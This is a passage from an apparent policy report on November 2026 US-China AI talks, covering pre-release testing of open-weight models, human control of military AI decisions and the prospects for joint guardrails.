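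Testing before release is the item most relevant to open models. If the two governments agreed on how to test a model's biological ability with its refusals removed, each could use the method on its own developers' models. But Bessent described an exchange of practices, which would not commit either side to stopping a release. Either government could use the incident channel to warn the other about a dangerous published model, but people would already have copied it by then.

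Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Veja, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The article lists biological weapons among the risks that concern both countries, but does not say that the leaders discussed them.

The most specific outcome was the leaders' agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their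 content or timing, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

The two governments' public positions make an early agreement on open weights unlikely. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi has promoted open-source AI as a way to help developing countries and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A limit on publishing weights would conflict with both positions. The two governments could agree to screen DNA orders without contradicting either position, but there is no public sign that they have taken this up. The leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits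 Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
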